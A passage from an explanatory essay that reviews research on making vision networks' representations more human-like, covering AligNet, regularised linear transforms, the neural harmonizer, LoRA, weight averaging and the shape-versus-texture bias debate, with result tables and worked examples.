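To see what the students had learned, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, using three types of picture triplet. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine triplets show only one, and boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another.

They also trained control students in the same way and from the same teacher, but without the human adjustment. The detailed results are in the supplement to the preprint of the same title (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). Each cell below gives the percentage of triplets on which a model agreed with the majority of people, for the original model, the control student and the AligNet student, in that order.

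| Model and what it originally learned to do | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, name ImageNet's categories | 36 / 56 / 68 | 46 / 57 / 60 | 89 / 92 / 94 |
| CapPa, write captions | 43 / 54 / 66 | 49 / 57 / 60 | 70 / 91 / 93 |
| DINOv1, find patterns without labels | 52 / 56 / 66 | 63 / 60 / 63 | 90 / 92 / 94 |
| DINOv2, the same with more pictures | 57 / 49 / 69 | 58 / 55 / 62 | 90 / 88 / 93 |
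| SigLIP, match pictures to text | 47 / 52 / 68 | 53 / 57 / 61 | 82 / 91 / 94 |
| One person against the majority | 62 | 66 | 89 |

The human data made the most difference on coarse triplets, where every AligNet student beat its control by at least nine points. ViT-B had been barely better than chance (33%). On fine triplets the gains were smaller, and DINOv1 did not improve. The students agree with the majority more often than a single person does on coarse and boundary triplets, but this doesn't make them better than people at the task, because a majority averages out individual quirks and so did the labels the students learned from.

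A further experiment confirmed that the human adjustment had changed which pictures the networks treat as similar. The researchers found the 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single category, on which the AligNet and control versions of ViT-B disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the contents of each pair were. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and at −0.12 with the control's. The control's similarities seemed to depend more on style, such as whether a photograph was in colour.

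On an older set of ratings, AligNet brought the models closer to people's judgements about animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles.

### What happened to ordinary performance

To measure performance on other tasks, the researchers froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its representations. In the hardest test, the classifier was trained on one example of each category. Across four models and ten image datasets, including birds, flowers, satellite images and slides of bowel tissue, accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases and fell slightly in the other eight. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds went up 2.7-fold.

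The gains were more consistent when the test pictures differed systematically from the training pictures. The BREEDS benchmarks train a classifier on some members of a category, such as Dalmatians and schnauzers for "dog", and test it on others, such as poodles. Every model improved on all four benchmarks, and ViT-B's accuracy more than doubled on one. Every model in the main comparison also improved on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

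A Max Planck Society press release, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), states that the models show "no loss in performance". This fairly describes the averages, but the eight small decreases and several results in the supplement contradict it. The SigLIP models got slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy photographs and at recognising objects in drawings and sculptures. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, improved little or got worse on the altered versions of ImageNet. DINOv1 got worse, by less than a percentage point, at judging which of two distorted image patches people would find closer to the original. Muttenthaler and colleagues reply that AligNet teaches clearer concepts and shouldn't be expected to help with damaged pictures or artistic styles.

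The control students made most of the same gains on one-shot tests, which weakens the case for the second view. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that the improvements are "in large part due to the teacher model and our distillation method". The human adjustment added a small further benefit. AligNet students beat their controls in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, which is too many to attribute to luck. Human data therefore did improve learning from few examples, but by much less than a comparison with the original models suggests.

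The human contribution may be larger on BREEDS. The teacher had produced the AligNet labels, yet it also improved on BREEDS after training on them, and some students outperformed it on one benchmark. The researchers take this as a hint that the human part of the labels mattered more than the teacher part. The teacher's improvement could also come from the extra training, so comparing the control students on BREEDS would be a stronger test.

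Models that started out stronger generally gained less, as we would expect from the pear example for learners that already have plenty of data. Another possible reason is that the teacher was a SigLIP model, so the SigLIP students probably had less to learn from it. Size alone did not reduce the benefit. Among three classifiers trained on ImageNet, the average gain with ten examples per category was 2.4 points for the smallest, 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest. Even the largest had only about 300 million weights, far fewer than current models have.

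A network that started from random weights and learned only from AligNet labels did about as well as the other students on two of the BREEDS benchmarks. But it scored only about 27% when given one example of each ImageNet category, against 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. The network learned from the labels how broad categories relate, but missed much of the detail that ordinary training supplies.

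### Why doesn't training for accuracy find it?

Training networks to recognise things mostly doesn't produce human organisation, although it should if that organisation makes them better at recognition. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared a wide range of models with the human choices in the THINGS dataset. A model's accuracy on ImageNet was almost uncorrelated with how well it matched people (the correlation was 0.10). Among models that had learned from pictures with text, the more accurate ones matched people less well. Bigger models did no better than smaller ones, and architecture hardly mattered, but the training data and the objective did.

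A defender of the second view can answer that the usual objectives reward a model for learning only part of what people know. A classifier that labels a lizard as a fern gets the same penalty as one that labels it a snake, if both gave the right answer the same probability. It must learn to tell lizards apart from whatever they are easily confused with, but it gets no direct reward for placing them nearer to fish than to fruit. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, which had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After AligNet training, lizards were closer to other animals.

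If this reply is right, knowing that lizards are animals should help a model little with categories it has already trained on, and more when it must extend a broad category to unfamiliar members. The results fit this prediction. Models that had trained on ImageNet gained least on new versions of the ImageNet test, while on BREEDS the gains were large and every model improved.

But the reply can't be a complete explanation, because training for accuracy does teach some broad groupings. The 2022 study included a second odd-one-out task, with answers taken from the broader groups in a standard image collection instead of from people, and the more accurate models did much better on it. Accuracy did not predict how well models picked out the relations people care about when three pictures have little in common.

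There is also evidence that networks contain much of the human organisation but give it less weight. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear step to each model in the 2022 study, much as they later did for the AligNet teacher, the models agreed with people substantially more often, including on judgements from other experiments. A linear step can stretch, shrink and mix what a representation already holds, but it can't add information about a picture. With this step, all the models trained on captioned pictures agreed with people on 60% to 61.5% of choices, whether they had seen 400 million pictures or 6.6 billion.

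Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found a compatible result using brain scans. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of variation, in the representations of networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that the networks had in common best matched activity in the human brain. Keeping fewer than ten dimensions per network preserved most of its similarity to the brain. Ordinary training thus seems to produce some human-like structure repeatedly, whether or not designers intend it. However, similarity to brain activity is a different measure from agreement on odd-one-out choices, and a network could do well on one and poorly on the other.

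Richer training may also close part of the gap without any data on human similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave their three-level test to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that handles text and images. It agreed with the majority on 61% of coarse triplets, 61% of fine ones and 90% of boundary ones. These rates are close to a single person's, though the coarse rate is still below that of the AligNet students. This weakens the objection, since training on more varied material does move models toward human organisation, but it also leaves less for a method like AligNet to add. The small or negative effects on SigLIP 2 are consistent with the strongest models already having most of the useful part of that organisation.

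The second view also gives no reason to copy people in everything. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that for problems such as protein folding, a network should match the laws of physics rather than human intuition. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that similarity judgements may differ between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement is "full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies", so a perfect match may not be desirable even in vision. Their method filters out some of these flaws, because a mistake that only a few participants make has little effect on a label that reflects thousands of them. However, the teacher learns mistakes that most people share and passes them on to every student.

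## The view that losses come from the method and can be avoided

On the third view, whether a model loses anything depends on the precautions taken in training. Human judgements bear on only part of what a network has learned, and if training rewards only agreement with people, the network can lose the rest. In the AligNet work, Muttenthaler and colleagues guarded against this with a penalty that kept their teacher's linear transformation close to a plain rescaling.

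The clearest evidence comes from an earlier study by several of the same researchers. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) fitted the same networks to the same human choices with and without such precautions.

### Three ways to fit the same judgements

The choices were the odd-one-out answers in the THINGS dataset, and the researchers used them to train only a linear step, Wx + b, on top of each frozen network. Let H be the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the transformed similarities give to the answer a person chose. A low H means a close human match. The "naive" transform minimises

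H + λ · ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. This penalty keeps the entries small, which reduces overfitting to the objects in THINGS, but it gives no credit for resembling the original representation. The "global" transform changes the penalty to

H + λ · ‖W − sI‖²

where I is the matrix that leaves every representation as it was and s is the average of the entries on W's diagonal. Now W pays for every departure from a plain rescaling. The "gLocal" transform (for global and local) adds one more term:

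(1 − α) · H + α · L + λ · ‖W − sI‖²

To compute L, the researchers take ImageNet photographs and convert each one's similarities to all the others into probabilities, so that its closest neighbours get most of the weight. L is the cross-entropy between these probabilities before and after the transform, so it grows when a photograph's neighbours change.

### How a feature disappears

A network with two features shows why the penalty matters. Suppose the first feature is 1 for animals and −1 for objects, and the second is 2 for spotted things and −2 for plain ones. A Dalmatian is then (1, 2), a brown cow (1, −2) and a spotted mug (−1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives a similarity of 3 for Dalmatian and mug, −3 for Dalmatian and cow, and −5 for cow and mug. The Dalmatian and mug are the most similar pair, so the network makes the cow the odd one out, while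 people choose the mug.

Let the linear step multiply the first number by a and the second by c. The probability of the human answer becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−2a²) + e^(8c² − 2a²))

Shrinking c always raises this probability, and it also lowers the naive penalty, which is λ(a² + c²). The naive transform therefore sets c to exactly zero. The global penalty works out as λ(a − c)²/2, which pulls c back toward a. With λ = 0.1 in both cases, the results are:

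| | a (animal or object) | c (spots) | Probability of choosing the mug | Distance between a Dalmatian and a Labrador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 4.0 |
| Naive | 1.35 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Global | 1.75 | 0.50 | 98% | 2.0 |

The Labrador, a plain animal, starts at (1, −2). The naive transform gives it the same representation as the Dalmatian, so no classifier using that representation could separate the breeds. Nobody had said that the two dogs look alike, because nobody had seen two dogs together. The global transform keeps half the distance between them and still gives the human answer, which only requires a to be more than twice c.

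Something similar happened in CLIP, a real network that OpenAI trained to match pictures to text. The naive transform reduced the distance between an otter and a warthog from 0.305 to 0.006. After the gLocal transform, it was 0.382. This pair was among those that the naive transform moved most. The naive transform also seemed to discard pose, colour, the number of objects and everything else about a picture except its meaning.

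### What the protection saved

To measure the losses, Muttenthaler and colleagues found each ImageNet test photograph's nearest neighbour and checked whether it was still the nearest after the transform. They also trained simple classifiers on five examples per category. Finally, they tested anomaly detection, in which a system sees pictures of one category and must flag pictures of anything else. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-L/14, the large version of the model, trained on OpenAI's collection of captioned pictures (WIT).

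| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Photographs that keep their nearest neighbour | 100% | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Average accuracy with five examples per category | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Average anomaly-detection score | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

The two transforms match people almost equally well, but the naive one lowers few-shot accuracy by 20 points, while the other raises it by two. Researchers who tried only the naive transform would have wrongly concluded that matching people more closely causes a steep loss in few-shot learning. The naive transform did improve anomaly detection for this model, probably because spotting a picture from a different category depends less on fine detail than few-shot learning does.

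Most of the protection came from the simpler penalty. The global transform kept 73.7% of nearest neighbours and scored 69.92% on the five-example tests, so the neighbour term added nothing to accuracy on this model. It added at most 0.6 points on the other CLIP models. The researchers chose λ and α by human match alone, so they are unlikely to have got the results on the other tasks by tuning for them.

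A control experiment tested whether the human choices in the data mattered. In every triplet, the person's choice was replaced at random with one of the other two pictures, and the gLocal transform was then fitted to these "human-adversarial" triplets as before. On every CLIP model, the adversarial version did slightly worse than the original network and much worse than the version fitted to real choices. This rules out the possibility that any linear step with the same penalties would help. But the adversarial answers are wrong by design, so the control can't show that human similarities work better than other sensible ones, such as those from a dictionary's hierarchy of categories.

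The protection was also incomplete. Two CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures, lost about half a point on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and about one point on a set of textures. These are the most fine-grained datasets in the comparison.

Networks that had learned only to name ImageNet's categories did worse. For ResNet-50, the gLocal transform raised accuracy from 49% to 59% on one BREEDS benchmark, but lowered it from 48% to 45% on CIFAR-100 and from 54% to 51% on textures. The accuracy of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 26% to 19% on scenes. Anomaly detection mostly got worse too. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that the transform works only if a network already represents the concepts people use, and that ImageNet networks may not. Because the transform is linear, it can't create a missing concept, so it may distort other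 features into a poor substitute.

### Adding human data while the network learns its task

The naive transform optimises for human judgements after ordinary training has ended. Another option is to keep the ordinary task in the objective while training on the human data, so that any damage to performance on that task immediately raises the training loss. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) did this with data on which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object.

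Fel and colleagues used data from ClickMe, an online game in which a player reveals parts of a picture until a network recognises what it shows. The clicks on nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures gave maps of the regions people consider important. For a network, the equivalent map shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would change its answer. Fel and colleagues computed these maps for 84 existing networks and scored how well they matched people's, on a scale where 100% is how well people match each other.

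No network scored above 38% on its match with people, and the more accurate recent ones scored lower. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%, no better than a network with 63% accuracy. A map that averaged all the human clicks, and so pointed to the middle of every picture, beat half the networks. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found a similar trend with a different measure, people's sensitivity to distortions in pictures. Larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation raised accuracy but lowered the match with people.

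These comparisons look like support for the first view, that gains in one place cost something in another. But they describe networks that nobody had trained to match people. Fel and colleagues went on to train four networks with a "neural harmonizer", which minimises

classification error + λ₁ · (difference between network map and human map) + λ₂ · Σθ²

where θ stands for the network's weights. They compare the maps at several levels of blur, because clicks are imprecise, and count only the regions that stand out as important. Pictures without a human map contribute only to the classification error.

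For the vision transformer ViT, human match rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0's human match rose a great deal but its accuracy barely rose. The harmonised networks also behaved more like people on a test they had not been trained for. Fel and colleagues asked 199 people to decide within about half a second whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal, and measured how accuracy rose as more of the important regions became visible. The harmonised ViT's curve was closer to the human curve than the ordinary ViT's was.

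The harmonizer changed how pixels affect ViT's decisions. But maps of ViT's attention, the internal mechanism that controls how information moves between parts of a picture, matched people about equally well with the harmonizer (0.38) and without it (0.39).

The experiment shows that the trade-off across existing networks was not a fixed limit, but it is weaker evidence about performance on other tasks. The accuracy figures are for ImageNet, the task the networks were trained on, and a network that had learned to ignore backgrounds might do worse at recognising scenes. Human maps also show where the object is in the picture, so some of the gain may come from that extra information and not from anything specific to human vision. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe without the maps reproduces the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16, so the recipe is unlikely to have caused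 the gains in those two networks. The check did not include ViT, which benefited most.

A non-human source of bias can work in the same way. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a task while rewarding them for matching another network's internal similarities, layer by layer. Networks with no built-in structure for images normally overfit immediately on ImageNet, but they stopped doing so when matched to a network designed for images. This worked even when the second network had random weights and so could contribute only the bias of its design.

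Training on human data can also come first. *Beginning with You* (2025) describes a model that started from weights trained on human triplet judgements and then learned from 15 million pictures with text. This order avoids overwriting skills because the model has none yet, but the later training can undo the human bias.

### Small added modules

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most developers would have to change a finished one. They can penalize distance from the old weights, or they can freeze those weights and train small modules alongside them. The usual choice of module is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix and modules of rank 16, training adjusts 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. Removing the modules restores the original model exactly.

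Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, used LoRA to train video models on human similarity judgements. They collected 49,484 choices from 245 people about which of three short clips of two people interacting was the odd one out. Training changed less than 2% of each model's parameters. On clips not used in training, one model, V-JEPA 2.1, explained 0.058 of the variation in human similarity judgements before training and 0.165 after. Disagreement among people limits the share a model can explain to about 0.213. A control model trained on similarities between written captions of the clips reached only 0.123, so the human choices contributed information that the captions did not.

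Garcia and Isik then tested whether two of their models could still recognise actions in UCF101, a collection of videos showing 101 kinds of human action. V-JEPA 2.1 improved from 78.17% to 80.31%, and TimeSformer fell from 95.75% to 95.70%, a change well within the variation between runs. This is a good result, but the test of side effects was fairly easy, because participants were told to focus on what the people were doing, which is also what UCF101 tests. Recognising the place or counting the objects in the background would have been a harder test.

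LoRA did not prevent losses in a broader set of tests. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained image models on NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. The pictures in a triplet show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects, and people had agreed unanimously on which two were more alike. The models got better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, and at matching garments in customers' photographs to the shop's pictures of them. They also improved in most comparisons on outlining objects and judging depth, but they often got worse at classifying natural photographs. On their website, Sundaram and colleagues list datasets of flower species and pet breeds among the losses, and suggest that training on NIGHTS blurs categories that look alike, much as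 happened with the Dalmatian and the Labrador.

The dog example also shows why a small module is not enough to prevent losses. LoRA limits how many directions of a representation can change, but a single direction can encode the whole difference between two breeds. Setting the second feature to zero and leaving the first alone is a rank-one change, the smallest that LoRA can make.

The choice of human data mattered at least as much. When Sundaram and colleagues trained on THINGS instead of NIGHTS, with the same number of triplets and the same settings, counting and garment search got worse. They argue that THINGS teaches broad conceptual similarity, which is irrelevant to those tasks. But unlike gLocal, their training objective had no term to preserve the original similarities, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from unsuitable data and how much from the lack of that term. They also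 found signs that training too long on human judgements harms other tasks, which fits the third view better.

### Averaging and switching

A developer who has both the old weights and the new ones can average them:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_old + λ · θ_new

Averaging requires no further training. In the dog example, averaging the original and naive steps equally gives a = 1.17 and c = 0.50. The breeds stay as far apart as under the global transform, but the probability of the human answer is 65% instead of 98%. Averaging pulls every part of the model back by the same proportion, while a penalty during training lets the useful changes go further.

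Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged the weights of base language models, trained only to predict text, with the weights of the same models after instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests. They mainly used a variant of averaging that follows an arc between the two sets of weights. Instruction tuning had made the models badly overconfident. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on a set of hard exam questions rose from 0.02 to 0.53, and accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. The best blend was over four points more accurate than the tuned model, and so more accurate than the base model too, and it recovered much of the lost calibration.

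Averaging the base and tuned models also improved the match with human answers. On SimBench, which scores how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give, the base model scored 7.7, the tuned model 18.2 and the best blend 20.4. This supports the third view only indirectly, since neither original model had been trained on measured human behaviour. Picking the best blend after seeing the scores makes the method look slightly better than it is, although Hu and colleagues report that an equal mix works well across benchmarks. Averaging also brings back unwanted behaviour from the base model, as blends closer to it produced more toxic text.

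Switching avoids a permanent compromise by applying the human-like mode only where someone wants it. With LoRA, a program can use the added modules when a user asks which pictures look alike and leave them out when the user asks for a dog's breed. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) describes a system that lets the user adjust the degree of tuning. The system runs an original model and a preference-tuned one side by side and mixes their scores for each possible next token in a proportion the user sets. It was trained on preferences between answers, not on measured human errors or similarities.

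Switching guarantees that a task performed in the old mode loses no performance, but it requires storing or running more than one version. Something also has to choose the mode, and many tasks need both at once. For example, a person sorting unfamiliar dogs might want human-like broad categories and precise breeds in the same answer.

### When two demands need the same feature

All of these methods preserve old abilities by limiting how much the model changes. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that with a very large λ, the global transform returns the original representation, up to a rescaling. Performance on other tasks is then unchanged, but so is the match to human judgements. A penalty can improve that match without hurting other tasks only when human judgements and those tasks depend on different parts of the representation.

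In CLIP, aligning the representations with human judgements mostly rearranged broad categories. The detail that separates similar pictures lay largely in other directions and could stay as it was. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the transforms separately in the ten directions along which representations vary most and in the other 758. The gLocal version resembled the naive one in the top ten and the original in the rest.

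Now suppose both demands concern the same weight w. People's judgements fit best at w = 0 and some other task at w = 1. Minimising

(1 − α) · w² + α · (w − 1)²

gives w = α. At α = 0.5, each demand is left with an error of 0.25, and changing α only shifts error from one to the other. With a separate weight for each demand, both errors could be zero.

The losses on flowers and pets may be conflicts of this kind, if people judged two pictures nearly identical where a botanist would see two species. Even then, a network can agree with people and still keep a small gap between the species, because an odd-one-out choice depends only on which two pictures are closest. A classifier with enough examples could use that gap, though one with five examples might miss it.

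Limiting a change can also limit its benefits: a model can come to match people better on one task without becoming more human-like on another. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) describes a vision-language model trained on people's judgements of whether towers of blocks would fall. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with people reached 0.35 on similar towers and 0.31 on towers that looked different, but was −0.01 on questions about cause and effect.

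No single loss can refute the third view, but gradually relaxing the penalty would test it. If matching humans and performing well on other tasks are separate demands, human match should rise most of the way before any other score falls, but if they depend on the same features, the other scores should fall from the start. Hu and colleagues traced a curve like this for instruction tuning and found that accuracy in the larger models peaked near the middle. Muttenthaler and colleagues' main results use only the setting with the best human match for each model, so the small losses on CIFAR-100 and textures could come from a real conflict or from a penalty that was slightly too weak.

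## Does a preference for shape over texture cause better recognition?

To measure how a model's other scores change as it becomes more human-like, researchers need a human bias that they can both measure and adjust. In image networks, the bias they have studied most is the preference for shape over texture. Early experiments suggested that networks with this preference recognise objects better, as the second view predicts, but later experiments showed that much of the improvement had other causes.

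### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across the whole picture.) They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The set had 1,280 pictures from 16 everyday categories. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to cut short further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

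The test's score is

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture. All other answers drop out.

People scored 95.9%, now the human reference for this test. ResNet-50 scored 22%, and three other standard networks scored between 17% and 43%. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. A separate group of people still often chose the shape when the researchers told them to ignore it and answer by texture.

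Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of the score in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. It doesn't measure how often a network correctly names either the shape or the texture. A network that named the shape in 24 pictures, the texture in one, and something unrelated in the remaining thousand or so would score 96%, the same as people.

### Training on repainted photographs

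Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still ranked the right category among its top five for 70% of ImageNet's test photographs. To make texture useless for telling categories apart, the researchers repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left outlines largely intact. A small-patch network trained and tested on the repainted pictures scored only 10% on the same measure.

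An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The table compares it with networks trained on other mixtures of pictures. Detection means finding objects in a different dataset and drawing boxes around them. Corruption error measures mistakes on pictures damaged in 15 ways, such as by noise, blur or snow, and is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100.

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
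|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network trained on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary ones alone beat the standard network on all three measures. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that a shape-based representation has practical advantages, and suggested that such a representation also explains why people cope so well with distorted pictures.

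However, the network trained only on repainted pictures weakens that explanation. Its shape bias was close to the human level in many categories, yet it was no better at detection and no more robust on average. It was more robust to noise but less robust to blur and changes in brightness. It also lost 16 points on ImageNet, partly because its last 60 passes of training contained no ordinary photographs. Only networks trained on both repainted pictures and ordinary photographs improved in detection and average robustness.

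The best network also had more training. It started from weights already trained on ImageNet, then was trained for 45 passes through the doubled dataset and 60 more through the ordinary one. The comparison includes no network given the same extra training on ordinary pictures alone, so the extra training could account for the 0.6-point gain on ImageNet.

### Raising shape bias step by step

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a similar shift with a less drastic method than repainting. They used ordinary data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures. They first showed that CNNs have no trouble with shape as such, since networks trained directly on conflict pictures learned to sort them by shape at least as easily as by texture.

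One cause of the texture bias is random cropping, a standard training technique. The crops can be as small as 8% of a picture, so they often hide an object's overall shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

They then went back to random crops and added other changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. They measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on hand-drawn sketches of the same categories.

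| Change added | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

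The network named the shape for 38.3% of all conflict pictures, up from 11.7%, so the rise in shape bias was not an artefact of nonsense answers.

The first two changes raised shape bias by 11 points and accuracy on sketches by almost seven, and did not change accuracy on photographs. The next four doubled the shape bias again, but they lowered accuracy on photographs by almost six points and raised it on sketches by only 1.5. The first two changes fit the third view, because they made the network more human-like without reducing its accuracy on photographs, its main task.

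It is less clear that the shape preference caused the later losses. The largest single drop came with the larger crops, which give the network less variety to learn from and so could lower accuracy whether or not it prefers shape. It is just as unclear whether the preference caused the gain on sketches. Distorting colours produced most of that gain, but only a small part of the total rise in shape bias.

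### Robustness without a preference for shape

To find out whether shape bias causes robustness, researchers need to change shape bias without changing other things that might affect robustness. For this, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) used edge maps in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* Edge maps are black-and-white line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Like repainting, they keep an object's shape and remove its texture, but they don't add a variety of painting styles. If a preference for shape makes networks robust, training on edge maps should make them robust too.

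The researchers trained small networks on 20 ImageNet categories, using different combinations of edge maps, style transfer and photographs. For nearly all the networks, the last round of training included ordinary photographs, and every network reached about 87% accuracy on these. The table shows how the networks classified 100 conflict pictures, their resulting shape bias, and their average accuracy on corrupted pictures.

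| Special training pictures | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

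Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by the number of shape answers. By that measure, a network trained on edge maps had a stronger shape bias than one trained on repainted photographs (46 against 34), but it was slightly less robust than a network with no special training. On the usual ratio, which also counts texture answers, the edge-map network scores lower than the one trained on repainted photographs because it named the texture more often.

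Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a byproduct. Their conclusion holds on either measure. The most robust network was trained on the blended pictures, yet only the ordinary network preferred shape less. Every network trained on repainted pictures of some kind was more robust than both networks trained without them. They found the same with 200 categories and with several larger networks.

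A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks already contain a good deal of information about shape. When a network trained on photographs was tuned on repainted pictures, with only the numbers that rescale its internal signals allowed to change, its shape answers on 400 conflict pictures rose from 63 to 130. The linear steps that brought out human-like similarities in frozen networks likewise drew on information already present.

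### The same network trained 48 ways

If a preference for shape helped recognition in general, networks with more of it should do better across many tests. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) looked for this pattern in 48 networks in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* All were ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, so they differed in training method but not in architecture or image source.

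Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. The pattern was roughly the same on ImageNet-A, a collection of hard natural photographs, where only strongly texture-biased networks improved noticeably. Shape bias correlated with better recognition of sketches, cartoons and other renditions, but only moderately.

The results also depended on the type of training. Among networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool the network, performance first rose and then fell as shape bias increased. The networks that performed best on renditions and at resisting such attacks relied on shape and texture about equally.

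These are correlations, and the adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another, so Gavrikov and Keuper don't claim that shape bias lowers accuracy. They conclude that no single bias they measured predicts how well a network generalises. A developer who wants better recognition therefore has little reason to aim for a high shape bias. These results aren't evidence against other ways of making networks more human-like, such as AligNet's similarity judgements or the attention maps that Fel and colleagues used, since neither targets a preference for shape.

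### Do the networks really prefer texture?

The cue-conflict test may also have exaggerated the difference between people and networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three problems with it:

- The "texture" in the pictures often includes colour and recognisable pieces of shape. A chair texture, for instance, can contain parts of chairs.
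- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture gets more evidence for texture than for shape.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away texture, converted pictures to grey, or cut them into square tiles and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling nine large tiles destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts whole, while shuffling 36 small ones breaks up the parts too. Twenty people and twelve networks then classified the altered pictures, and the people chose from a list of words instead of icons.

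A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy on pictures without texture and 83% on pictures cut into nine shuffled tiles, but only 28% with 36 tiles. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel. People also found the 36 tiles hardest, but kept 76% of their accuracy. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% on the same test, so most of the first network's weakness there came from its training. CLIP came closest to people on smoothed pictures and both sizes of tile, and matched them almost exactly on the 36 tiles.

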